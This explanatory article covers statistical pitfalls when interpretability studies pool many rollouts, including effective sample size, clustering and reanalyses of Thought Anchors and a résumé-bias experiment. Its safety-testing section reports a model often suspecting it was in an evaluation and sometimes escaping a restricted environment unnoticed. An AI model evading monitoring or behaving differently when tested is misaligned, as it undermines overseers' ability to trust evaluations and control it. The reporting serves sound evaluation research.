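# Statistical practice for interpretability claims that pool many model rollouts

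## How are single explanations turned into general claims?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Much of this work takes one answer from one model and shows which sentence of the model's written reasoning changed that answer, or which internal component carried the decisive information. An account of one piece of behaviour like this is a local explanation. Researchers usually go on to pool hundreds or thousands of local explanations and make an aggregate claim, a statement about how a model, a task or a method works in general. Whether the pooled cases support that claim is a fairly difficult statistical question, because the cases usually come from a small number of prompts and from a model that answers partly at random.

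### The objects of study

A language model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and picks each one partly by chance, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. A rollout is one complete run from a given prompt, including the reasoning, any actions and the answer. Researchers also call the run an episode when the model acts in an environment, such as a simulated computer network. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working towards its answer. A model asked how many bits a certain number has may write eighty sentences of attempts, doubts and calculations before it answers "19". A researcher can cut that trace after the twelfth sentence and let the model continue from there a hundred times. This is called resampling, and it shows how much the outcome could still vary at that point.

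Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off those numbers, such as whether the current sentence expresses doubt. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activations into many learned directions, called features, each active on few inputs; one feature might respond almost only to legal citations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, such as the few attention heads (parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that a model uses to complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers who pool features or circuits over many prompts are generalising from individual cases, just as they are when they pool sentences.

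### Four statistical terms from one experiment

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) disabled 512 of the 1,920 attention heads in a reasoning model, choosing heads they suspected were especially important in one condition and control heads from the same layers in the other. The intact model's accuracy on 32 mathematics problems was 64.1%. It fell to 27.7% without the suspected heads and to 37.3% without the control heads.

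The null hypothesis is the statement of no effect that a significance test tries to reject. Here it would be that the choice between the two sets of heads makes no difference to accuracy. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bogdan and colleagues report p = .02, so if the choice made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about 2 of every 100 repetitions. (It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true, which is a common misreading.)

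Effect size is how large the difference is, here 9.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions. Readers can work one out from the published test statistic, t = 2.55 with 31 degrees of freedom. Dividing 9.6 by 2.55 gives a standard error of about 3.8 points, and multiplying that by 2.04, the usual factor for 31 degrees of freedom, gives 7.7. The interval therefore runs from about 1.9 to 17.3 points. The experiment is decent evidence that the suspected heads matter more than the control heads, but the difference could be large or very small.

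### The usual pipeline

Most studies that pool local explanations go through the same steps. At each of them someone makes a choice that can move the result.

1. Choose the prompts. They may be benchmark problems, hand-written puzzles or simulated office tasks. Researchers often filter them, and the filter changes which problems the result is about.
2. Sample rollouts. The researchers send each prompt to the model, often many times, with a "temperature" setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each token. Bogdan and colleagues set it to 0.6. Near 0 the model would write almost the same trace every time.
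3. Cut the rollouts into units, which can be tokens, sentences or longer passages.
4. Score each unit. The score might be the unit's effect on the final answer, the attention that later text pays to it, or the output of a probe.
5. Label each unit by type. A second language model usually does this, since nobody wants to read thousands of sentences by hand, and its mistakes carry over into everything that follows.
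6. Pool the scores, typically as an average for each label.
7. Report a general statement, such as "planning sentences matter most".

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) defend two of these choices in *Thought Branches*, a later project by largely the same team. They advise studying distributions over many reasoning trajectories, because a single rollout is only one draw from a random process. They also favour the sentence as the unit of analysis, and suggest thinking of the sentences in a trace as the counterpart of the intermediate activations that researchers study within a single pass through a model.

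By the end of step 5, the researcher has many local explanations, each of which may be well supported. They make the general claim only in steps 6 and 7, which in practice can take a few lines of code and one sentence of an abstract.

### Thought Anchors in detail

*Thought Anchors* has careful local explanations, and its published design is complete enough to count the problems, traces and completions behind them. Bogdan and colleagues asked which sentences of a reasoning trace steer the rest. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model from DeepSeek, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. They kept 10 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A middling success rate suits the method because when a model always reaches the right answer, no sentence can change the outcome and every score is near zero. For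 each problem they generated one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144.2 sentences, and at each sentence the team had the model complete the trace 100 times.

Earlier work often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this, calling it forced-answer importance. They stopped the trace at a sentence and appended a phrase that made the model give its final answer immediately. They did this 100 times at every position. A sentence scored high if the distribution of forced answers changed from just before it to just after it.

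The trouble is that a calculation late in the trace may be necessary for the answer and yet bound to come, because an earlier sentence has already committed the model to it. Forcing an answer early cuts that calculation off, so the earlier sentence gets no credit. Counterfactual importance repairs this by letting the model reason to the end. Call the original sentence S, and let T be the sentence that the model writes in its place when it resamples from that point. A is the final answer when S stays in the trace, and A′ is the final answer when T replaces it. Then

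importance(S) = D_KL [ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p is the distribution of answers over the rollouts, and T ≉ S restricts the comparison to replacements that differ in meaning from S. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. To compute it, one multiplies each answer's probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's probability in the second, then adds up the results. As an invented example, suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of rollouts that keep the sentence and "20" in 20%, but the shares are 40% and 60% in rollouts with a different sentence. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The importance would be 0 if the sentence made no difference to the shares.

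Counting only replacements with different meanings matters because a model often restates a removed sentence in other words. Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a replacement as different if its similarity to the original fell below 0.8, the median in their data, so about half of all replacements count. For some sentences far fewer do, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisy when fewer than 10 of the 100 replacements differ.

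GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Sentences that carry out calculations ranked highest by forced-answer importance, while those that state a plan or manage uncertainty ranked highest by counterfactual importance. Managing uncertainty includes backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"). The counterfactual ranking is the paper's main result, and the paper calls the influential sentences thought anchors.

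One of their traces shows why the measures differ. The problem asks how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Expected accuracy falls over sentences 6 to 12. It jumps at sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal instead, because the conversion leads to 419,430 and then to the correct answer of 19 bits. When the researchers forced immediate answers, they missed the role of sentence 13 entirely, because it starts a calculation but contains no arithmetic itself.

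This is convincing as a local explanation, and a reader can check it against the printed transcript. The pooled result needs a different check, starting with the sample size. Twenty traces averaging 144.2 sentences, with 100 rollouts per sentence, make 288,400 rollouts. These yield at most 2,884 sentence scores, and fewer in practice, because the team dropped sentences after the point where the model gave one answer in more than 98% of resamples. About 15.5% of sentences state plans, which would be about 450 sentences, or 22 per trace. The 20 traces come from only 10 problems. Rollouts of the same problem resemble one another, so for a claim about mathematics problems in general, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 288,400.

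Besides resampling, Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. In a separate test, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how later text changed. They regard the agreement among the three methods as support for their overall account, but that agreement is weak. Across sentences, resampling scores have an average correlation of 0.22 with receiver-head scores and a correlation of 0.20 with scores from the blocking test, where 1 is perfect agreement. The methods also disagree about sentences in which the model checks its own work, which receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance. All three methods used the same 20 traces, so their agreement cannot show that the pattern would hold on other problems.

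The authors repeated the resampling on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same ten questions, and found the same ordering of sentence types. They think this suggests that their approach captures "fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning", though elsewhere they call the work preliminary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the attention-based method to a third model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a different language model as labeller, and again finds that many of the influential sentences concern planning or self-reflection. This is encouraging, but all three models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they are a poor sample of reasoning models in general.

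### One prompt in depth, or twelve models at once

Some researchers try to describe everything a model does with a single prompt. In global chain-of-thought analysis, they generate 1,000 traces from one model on one prompt, split them into short steps, and group steps that mean the same thing, so "1+2=3" and "2+1=3" go in the same group. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and each trace becomes a path through the nodes. The graph is about 1/35 the size of the original text.

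A graph like that can look meaningful whatever text goes into it, so the researchers tested it by prediction. They picked about 100 partial traces per prompt and resampled each 150 times to find how often the model reached the correct answer. Then they predicted that rate from the 20 stored traces whose paths best matched the partial one. Across six hand-written test puzzles, the graph had the lowest average error of the methods compared, roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, a strong Google model, when that model could read 20 sample traces. Several simpler methods did worse than guessing 50% every time. The errors were still sizeable, and the partial traces came from the same 1,000 used to build the graph, so the test provides little evidence about other prompts. Within its one prompt, though, the test could have refuted the claim, which an average over labelled sentences cannot do.

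The method also changes how we might interpret the account of sentence 13. In a collection of traces on the same base-16 problem, the researchers found two main strategies, converting to decimal and counting four bits per digit. Many traces switched between them repeatedly, and one switched four times. A change of strategy can seem like a turning point in a single trace, but comparison with hundreds of others suggests that such changes are routine on this prompt and that the traces differ in where the model happens to stop.

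In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models in 6 families, on 8 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Their units begin at sentences with stock openings, such as "let me check" or "wait let me". They counted a sentence's first three words as a signal of a reasoning move if all three were common words and the phrase occurred in at least 100 traces and 3 datasets. A clustering algorithm sorted the 5,464 openings that qualified into seven groups, which they call operators and name backtracking, hypothesizing, inferring, qualifying, grounding, constraining and initiating. Language-model judges given only the groups' descriptions and typical phrases assigned held-out passages to the right group 70 to 76% of the time, against 14% by chance. This test is partly circular, because Lee, Queen and Zou chose seven groups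 to maximise agreement with one of those judges.

All seven operators appeared in every model, which is the basis for a claim about reasoning models in general, but their proportions differed a good deal. A classifier that used operator patterns and characteristic phrases identified the source model correctly 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. It misattributed 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B traces to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which supports the suspicion that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

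Lee and colleagues also related the operators to success. Across all problems, correct traces contained more committed steps and incorrect traces more hedging and revising. They measured how well the balance between the two kinds of step separated correct from incorrect traces using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.76 on easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, and 0.48 on problems that fewer than a third solved. The general claim that hesitant traces tend to be wrong is therefore true of the pooled data but doesn't help identify wrong traces on hard problems.

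*ReasonOps* and *Thought Anchors* report findings about backtracking that seem to conflict but can both be true. In *ReasonOps*, Lee and colleagues had a language model classify 1,294 instances of backtracking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model classified 85.4% as local re-checks of one calculation or fact, and only 1.6% as changes of strategy. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues rank backtracking sentences among the most important. A re-check of one sum is local in scope, but it can still change the final answer if the sum was wrong. The papers also use different benchmarks, and the uncertainty category in *Thought Anchors* covers more than sentences that open with "wait". *ReasonOps* did not test what happens when a backtracking sentence is removed, so its 44,662 traces show only how often a move occurs and what it correlates with. *Thought Anchors* does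 measure what a sentence changes, using 20 traces.

### How far a claim reaches

The claims in these studies have very different scopes. From narrowest to widest:

| Scope | Example of a claim | What the researcher must sample repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| This trace | Sentence 13 turned this solution towards 19 bits | Continuations from one point |
| This prompt | On the base-16 problem, solutions alternate between two strategies | Whole traces of that prompt |
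| This task | On MATH problems, plans move the answer more than calculations do | Problems |
| This model | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B steers its reasoning through plans | Kinds of task |
| Models in general | Reasoning models share seven recurring moves | Model families |

Each row requires repeating something new, and more data of an earlier kind cannot substitute for it. Ten thousand continuations of sentence 13 would estimate its role in that trace precisely but add no evidence for the row about tasks. *Thought Anchors* has strong evidence about traces, with 100 continuations at every sentence, but surprisingly little about prompts, with only two traces for each. It uses ten problems to support its claim about a task, one kind of task to support its claim about a model, and two related models for anything broader. Global chain-of-thought analysis has its strongest evidence at the level of a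 single prompt. *ReasonOps* reaches the bottom row with 12 models, but only for a descriptive claim and only in English.

Authors seldom say how general a claim they are making. Readers can usually tell from the grammar, as when "the model backtracked here" becomes "the model backtracks" and then "models backtrack".

### An example from safety testing

Claims of this kind have started to matter outside research papers. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents on long tasks, and they commonly have another model watch the agent's actions and reasoning text to stop the agent before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before release, published its findings on this kind of oversight in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*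 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test episodes that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, test results are a weaker guide to ordinary use, so the figure matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

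It is also an aggregate claim, and the table helps to classify it as a claim about one model in one set of test scenarios. A pooled rate of 50% would have been ambiguous, since the model might have wondered in about half the episodes of every scenario or in every episode of half the scenarios. A rate of 96% is much less ambiguous because, if the scenarios had equal numbers of episodes, at most 4% of scenarios could have been free of such thoughts. But the high rate is not evidence about scenarios outside the set, least of all real work for users.

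The same label can also cover different measurements. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts from its own automated behavioural audit of the same model scored high for evaluation awareness, a figure that the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A transcript scored high only if it showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice. Considering that it might be in a test is a much weaker criterion. The two percentages come from different pools and use different definitions, but a reader who saw only the words "evaluation awareness" might think that one of them had to be wrong.

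Even when each rollout's label is clear, the pooled rate depends on which rollouts are counted. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests of whether models could break out of a restricted computing environment unnoticed, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest environment. That percentage excludes the episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of episodes there (0.36 × 0.45). A developer and a regulator might reasonably differ on whether they want to know how often the model succeeds when it tries or how often it escaped across all episodes in that environment.

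A rate of awareness also does not measure a rate of changed behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. For the 96%, what the model thought was being tested may therefore matter more than whether it suspected a test.

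## How many independent observations do many rollouts contain?

Two observations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. The usual formulas for error bars and p-values assume independence, but data from rollouts are rarely independent. They are nested, with tokens inside sentences, sentences inside rollouts, rollouts inside prompts, and prompts inside tasks such as competition mathematics or office email. Observations that share a rollout or a prompt tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

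The number of independent observations in a set of rollouts depends on the claim. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60 of 100 rollouts. Each rollout starts from the same prompt and is sampled separately, so for a claim about this problem the 100 rollouts are independent draws. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Rollouts of one prompt can differ a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software repair tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then followed different strategies.

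For a claim about problems in general, 100 rollouts of a single problem provide only one observation, though a precise one. If that problem happens to be easy, this affects all 100 rollouts, and running another 900 would not correct for it.

### The variance of a pooled average

Take K prompts with m rollouts each, and write the score of rollout j on prompt i as

Y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all prompts the claim covers, a_i is how far prompt i's own average lies from μ, and e_ij is the chance variation of a single rollout. Let a_i have variance σ_b² (between prompts) and e_ij variance σ_w² (within a prompt). The pooled average contains K different values of a_i and Km different values of e_ij, so

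Var(pooled average) = σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Km)

More rollouts per prompt shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between prompts, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). Writing σ² for the total variance and substituting σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1−ρ)σ² gives

Var(pooled average) = σ²/(Km) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The factor σ²/(Km) is the variance that Km independent observations would have. The bracket is the design effect, a term from survey statistics, where interviewers save on travel by questioning many people in the same town. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

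n_eff = Km / [1 + (m−1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, every rollout counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all rollouts of a prompt give the same score, so n_eff equals K. For values in between, n_eff cannot exceed K/ρ, no matter how many rollouts each prompt has.

| Design | Rollouts | n_eff at ρ = 0.1 | n_eff at ρ = 0.3 | n_eff at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts × 10 | 500 | 263 | 135 | 68 |
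| 50 prompts × 100 | 5,000 | 459 | 163 | 71 |
| 500 prompts × 10 | 5,000 | 2,632 | 1,351 | 685 |

With 50 prompts and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.3, raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 10 to 100 costs ten times as much and adds 28 effective observations. Spending the same money on new prompts, with 10 rollouts each, adds about 1,200. If a behaviour occurs in half of the 5,000 rollouts from the original 50 prompts, the naive 95% interval is ±1.4 percentage points, but an interval that accounts for the correlation is about ±7.7.

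When new prompts use none of the budget, the best design is as many prompts as possible with one rollout each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks then gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among 10. If writing and checking a new prompt uses as much of the budget as c rollouts, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest with m = √(c(1−ρ)/ρ) rollouts per prompt, where ρ is the share of variance that lies between prompts. At ρ = 0.3 and c = 100, m is about 15.

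Resampling studies can't use just one rollout per problem, because each sentence score summarizes many continuations, but they can spread their rollouts over more problems. *Thought Anchors* used 288,400 rollouts on ten problems. The same number would have covered 50 problems, with one trace per problem and 100 continuations at each of about 58 randomly chosen sentences per trace. This design would have given up complete coverage of each trace, which the paper's local explanations needed, but it would have provided a much better basis for the pooled ranking of sentence types.

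### How large ρ is in practice

Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times on each question of two benchmarks that require search and tool use. For the correctness of the final answer, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so the example with 0.3 is close to the best case. They consider a high ρ desirable because it means that the agent behaves consistently on a given question, but it also means that repeated runs add little information when rollouts are pooled.

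Their paper also shows how easy it is to write the wrong formula. Its first formula for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. For GPT-5 with search on 50 questions (3,200 runs, 77.3% correct), this formula would give an interval of ±1.5 points. The paper reports ±8.5 points, the interval you get by averaging each question's 64 runs and treating the 50 averages as the data.

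A similar problem arises when several questions share a source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model evaluations. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus a correction. To compute the correction, one multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for every pair of observations in the same cluster, sums these products (counting each pair in both orders), and divides by n², where n is the total number of observations. If observations in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

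In real results from Anthropic models, accounting for clustering increased the standard error by widely varying amounts. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the ratio was 1.88. RACE-H has about three questions per passage, and the ratio was 1.10. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. For MGSM, a design effect of 3.5 with ten versions per problem implies a ρ of about 0.28. Rollouts are usually repeated answers to the same questions, and Miller warns against computing one pooled standard error over such answers.

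Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect against the actual spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

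On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, a task's software project explained only about 3% of the variance, so one cannot assume that ρ from another study holds. Most of these figures also concern whether an answer was right, and sentence importance and probe outputs will each have their own ρ.

Estimating ρ takes a few lines of code, but the between-prompt variance needs a correction. The prompt averages vary partly because each contains chance variation from its m rollouts, so one has to subtract σ_w²/m from their variance. Mustahsan and colleagues omit this correction, which is probably why their estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest questions falls from 0.43 with 2 runs per question to 0.30 with 64.

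### When more rollouts do help

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms of the variance formula prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise comes from the questions being only a sample of those that could have been used. Averaging over more rollouts per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

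Data noise doesn't matter when the prompts tested are the only ones of interest. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a candidate needs to know only those questions. Similarly, a company that wants to know how its agent handles twelve fixed workflows can treat the twelve as the whole population, so more rollouts improve the answer. In intermediate cases, where researchers draw K prompts from a finite pool of N, the between-prompt term is multiplied by roughly 1 − K/N. Qiu found that omitting this factor overstated the spread on SWE-bench by 25 to 35%, because the designs sampled a large share of the available software projects.

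Comparisons on the same prompts are the more common exception. If a researcher measures two conditions on each prompt and takes the difference, whatever makes a prompt easy or hard in both conditions cancels. Data noise then comes only from how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part, which corresponds to a ρ below 0.2 for the differences. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part, so averaging 36 predictions per question would have cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

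*Thought Anchors* uses this paired form in its test of disabling attention heads. The test has 31 degrees of freedom for 32 problems, which indicates that it used one difference per problem, the right unit. Pairing would probably bring similar gains in other interpretability experiments that compare an intervention with a control on the same prompts, though Wang's data cover only scores for correct answers.

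Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce prediction noise. If a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging over rollouts no longer reduces any of it. Wang found roughly this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

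### What happens when researchers ignore nesting

The errors can be very large when the data are activations. In 2025 Paul Bogdan, first author of *Thought Anchors*, had a small reasoning model answer 50 multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations at one layer for each of the more than 10,000 tokens. He then trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. He tested it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The classifier was right over 90% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 2% of the time.

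Suppose someone uses the same tokens to train a probe to predict whether the model will give a wrong answer. If tokens from one response are in both the training and the test data, the probe can score very well without learning anything about errors, by identifying the response and predicting the label it had in training. On a new response, it might do no better than chance.

Bogdan's other example concerns correlations. For each of its 20 traces, *Thought Anchors* computed two matrices, each with between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, that measure in different ways how strongly each sentence influences each later one. If the two measures agreed in 11 traces and disagreed in 9, the split would be close to chance, and a sign test would give p = .82. But pooling 10,000 entries from each trace would make the same result look like 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, with a p-value of effectively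 zero.

The team avoided this by calculating one correlation per trace. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces, which gives p = .0004 if the traces are independent. But the traces come from ten problems, two from each. If the two exceptions come from different problems and both problems count as failures, the result is 8 out of 10 and p = .11. The strength of the evidence for mathematics problems in general lies somewhere between those figures.

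### The same mistake in psycholinguistics

Psychologists who study language have faced this problem too. In a typical experiment, 50 people might read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The researcher would average each person's reading times for nouns and for verbs, then test whether nouns were read faster across people. A significant result suggests that other people would show the same difference with *these* words. It doesn't show that nouns in general are read faster, because the 20 nouns may happen to be short or familiar. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researcher treats a small sample of words as fixed, as if it were the whole language.

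A researcher who runs 1,000 rollouts on ten prompts and generalises to all prompts has the same problem as someone who tests 1,000 people on ten words and generalises to all words. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes the same point about research on reasoning, where experimenters use a handful of syllogisms but want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often they produce false findings. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times the intended one, or at least 50% for a test designed to have a 5% rate. This happened with both F1, which tests across people, and F2, which tests across words. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the background variation, and larger values are stronger evidence of a difference. A combined statistic, min F′ =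 F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2), accounts for variation across both people and words.

Min F′ is stricter than separate tests by participants (F1) and by items (F2). With 30 people and 30 words, F1 and F2 must each exceed about 4.2 for significance at the 5% level. If F1 = 8 and F2 = 6, both are significant, but min F′ is 3.4, below its threshold of about 4.0. Forster and Dickinson found min F′ very conservative when words differ little from one another. According to *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?*, separate analyses by participants and by items remain the most frequent approach in language science. The field was also slow to absorb the criticism. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) were still correcting common misconceptions about it 26 years later, in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*.

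The analogy is closest for studies that run several models on the same problems, as *ReasonOps* did with twelve models. The data in these studies are crossed because every model is given the same problems, just as every participant is given the same words. A general claim about reasoning models has to hold across both models and problems.

### Recalculating the résumé experiment

Macar and colleagues published enough detail about one experiment in *Thought Branches* to let readers recalculate part of it. They studied how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decides whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. From an existing collection of prompts, they kept eight résumés on which the model's answer varied from run to run and was yes 46.3% of the time on average. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically male or female and Black or White. They generated 500 traces for each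 combination of résumé and name, 16,000 in total, and resampled the model once from each sentence.

For each résumé, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then grouped sentences with similar meanings. A group's effect is the average change in the probability of a yes from just before one of its sentences to just after. Across groups, this effect had a correlation of 0.25 (p = .004) with how much more often the group appeared for Black female candidates than for White male ones. Sentences that favour an interview were somewhat more common for Black women, which matches the direction of bias earlier researchers found in such decisions. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in this kind of reasoning, so the result offers a way to see how a hidden bias works.

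A reader can infer the sample size from a correlation and its p-value. For a correlation r among n independent points, t = r√(n−2)/√(1−r²). With r = 0.25 and n = 128, t is 2.90 and p is .004. With n = 256, p would be about .00005. Macar and colleagues describe 32 groups per résumé in their methods, which would make 256 points across the 8 résumés. But they used 16 per résumé in a related analysis, and the resulting 128 points fit the published p-value. With either count, the test treats every sentence group as an independent observation.

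But there are only eight résumés, and groups from the same résumé share a prompt and a set of traces. An analysis by résumé would calculate one correlation for each and test whether the eight are reliably above zero. The appendix lists ten groups per résumé, the five with the most positive effects and the five with the most negative. Within those lists the correlations are −0.15, 0.55, 0.33, 0.39, 0.50, 0.00, 0.54 and 0.37. Their mean is 0.32 with a standard error of 0.09, so t is 3.5 with 7 degrees of freedom, p is about .01, and the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.53. A test that assumes less about the shape of the data recalculates the mean for all 256 possible combinations of signs. Eight of those combinations give a mean at least as far from zero as the real one, so p is .03.

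These figures are only a rough guide, because groups with extreme effects tend to exaggerate a correlation. A proper test needs all the groups. Still, the relationship remains, though weaker, when the unit of analysis changes.

The résumés are not independent of each other either, which is a worse problem. Some version of the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" is on the list for every résumé, and it always raises the chance of a yes, by between 1.2 and 7.5 points. It is also more frequent for Black women on most résumés. Without this sentence, the mean of the eight correlations drops to 0.17 and p rises to about .2. Much of the pattern in the published lists therefore comes from one stock phrase that the model uses with all eight résumés, and the evidence for a broad shift across many kinds of sentence is weaker than p = .004 suggests. This doesn't refute the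 finding, because removing a group of similar sentences with a large effect would lower almost any correlation.

Another analysis in the same experiment handles nesting better. For each résumé separately, Macar and colleagues tested how far the choice of sentences accounts for the difference in decisions between the two groups of candidates. The observations here are traces, which are independent draws when the claim is about a single résumé. The result was significant for five of the eight résumés, and on average the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference. The count of significant résumés is more informative about how far the finding generalises than a p-value from 128 pooled points.

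### Neighbouring sentences share an estimate

Resampling creates a further dependence, between the estimated effects of adjacent sentences, that has nothing to do with the model. A sentence's effect is the estimated probability of a yes after that sentence minus the estimate after the previous one. The estimate after sentence 12 is therefore added when calculating the effect of sentence 12 and subtracted when calculating the effect of sentence 13. If that estimate is too high by chance, it makes the first effect too high and the second too low.

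If the estimates have independent errors with variance v, each effect, as the difference between two neighbouring estimates, has error variance 2v. The errors of two neighbouring effects have covariance −v, a correlation of −0.5, because the effects share an estimate with opposite signs. With 100 continuations per position and a probability near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points for each estimate and about 7 for each effect.

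The shared error makes an average over a run of adjacent sentences more precise, because the errors in the middle cancel and only those in the first and last estimates remain. But it makes comparisons between neighbours noisier. Suppose plans usually come just before calculations, and someone compares the two types. The difference between adjacent effects has error variance 6v, but a formula that assumes independence gives 4v, so the standard error comes out about 18% too small. Splitting the continuations at each position into two halves, and using one half for the sentence before and the other for the sentence after, removes the shared error but makes the effects noisier. Comparing averages for whole prompts also works, since any error shared within a prompt then stays inside one data point.

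In the résumé experiment, each position had only one continuation, so the noise matters more. A group that occurs once in each of a résumé's 2,000 traces would have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. More than half of the 80 listed effects are smaller than that.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to one number and analyse those numbers. A comparison of planning and calculation sentences would use one difference per prompt and a t-test over prompts. A question about a relationship, as with Bogdan's matrices, would use one correlation per trace or prompt. Readers can follow this method without special training, and it loses little when every prompt has the same number of rollouts. Its weakness is that the sample is often tiny, since ten problems give only ten numbers however many rollouts each has.

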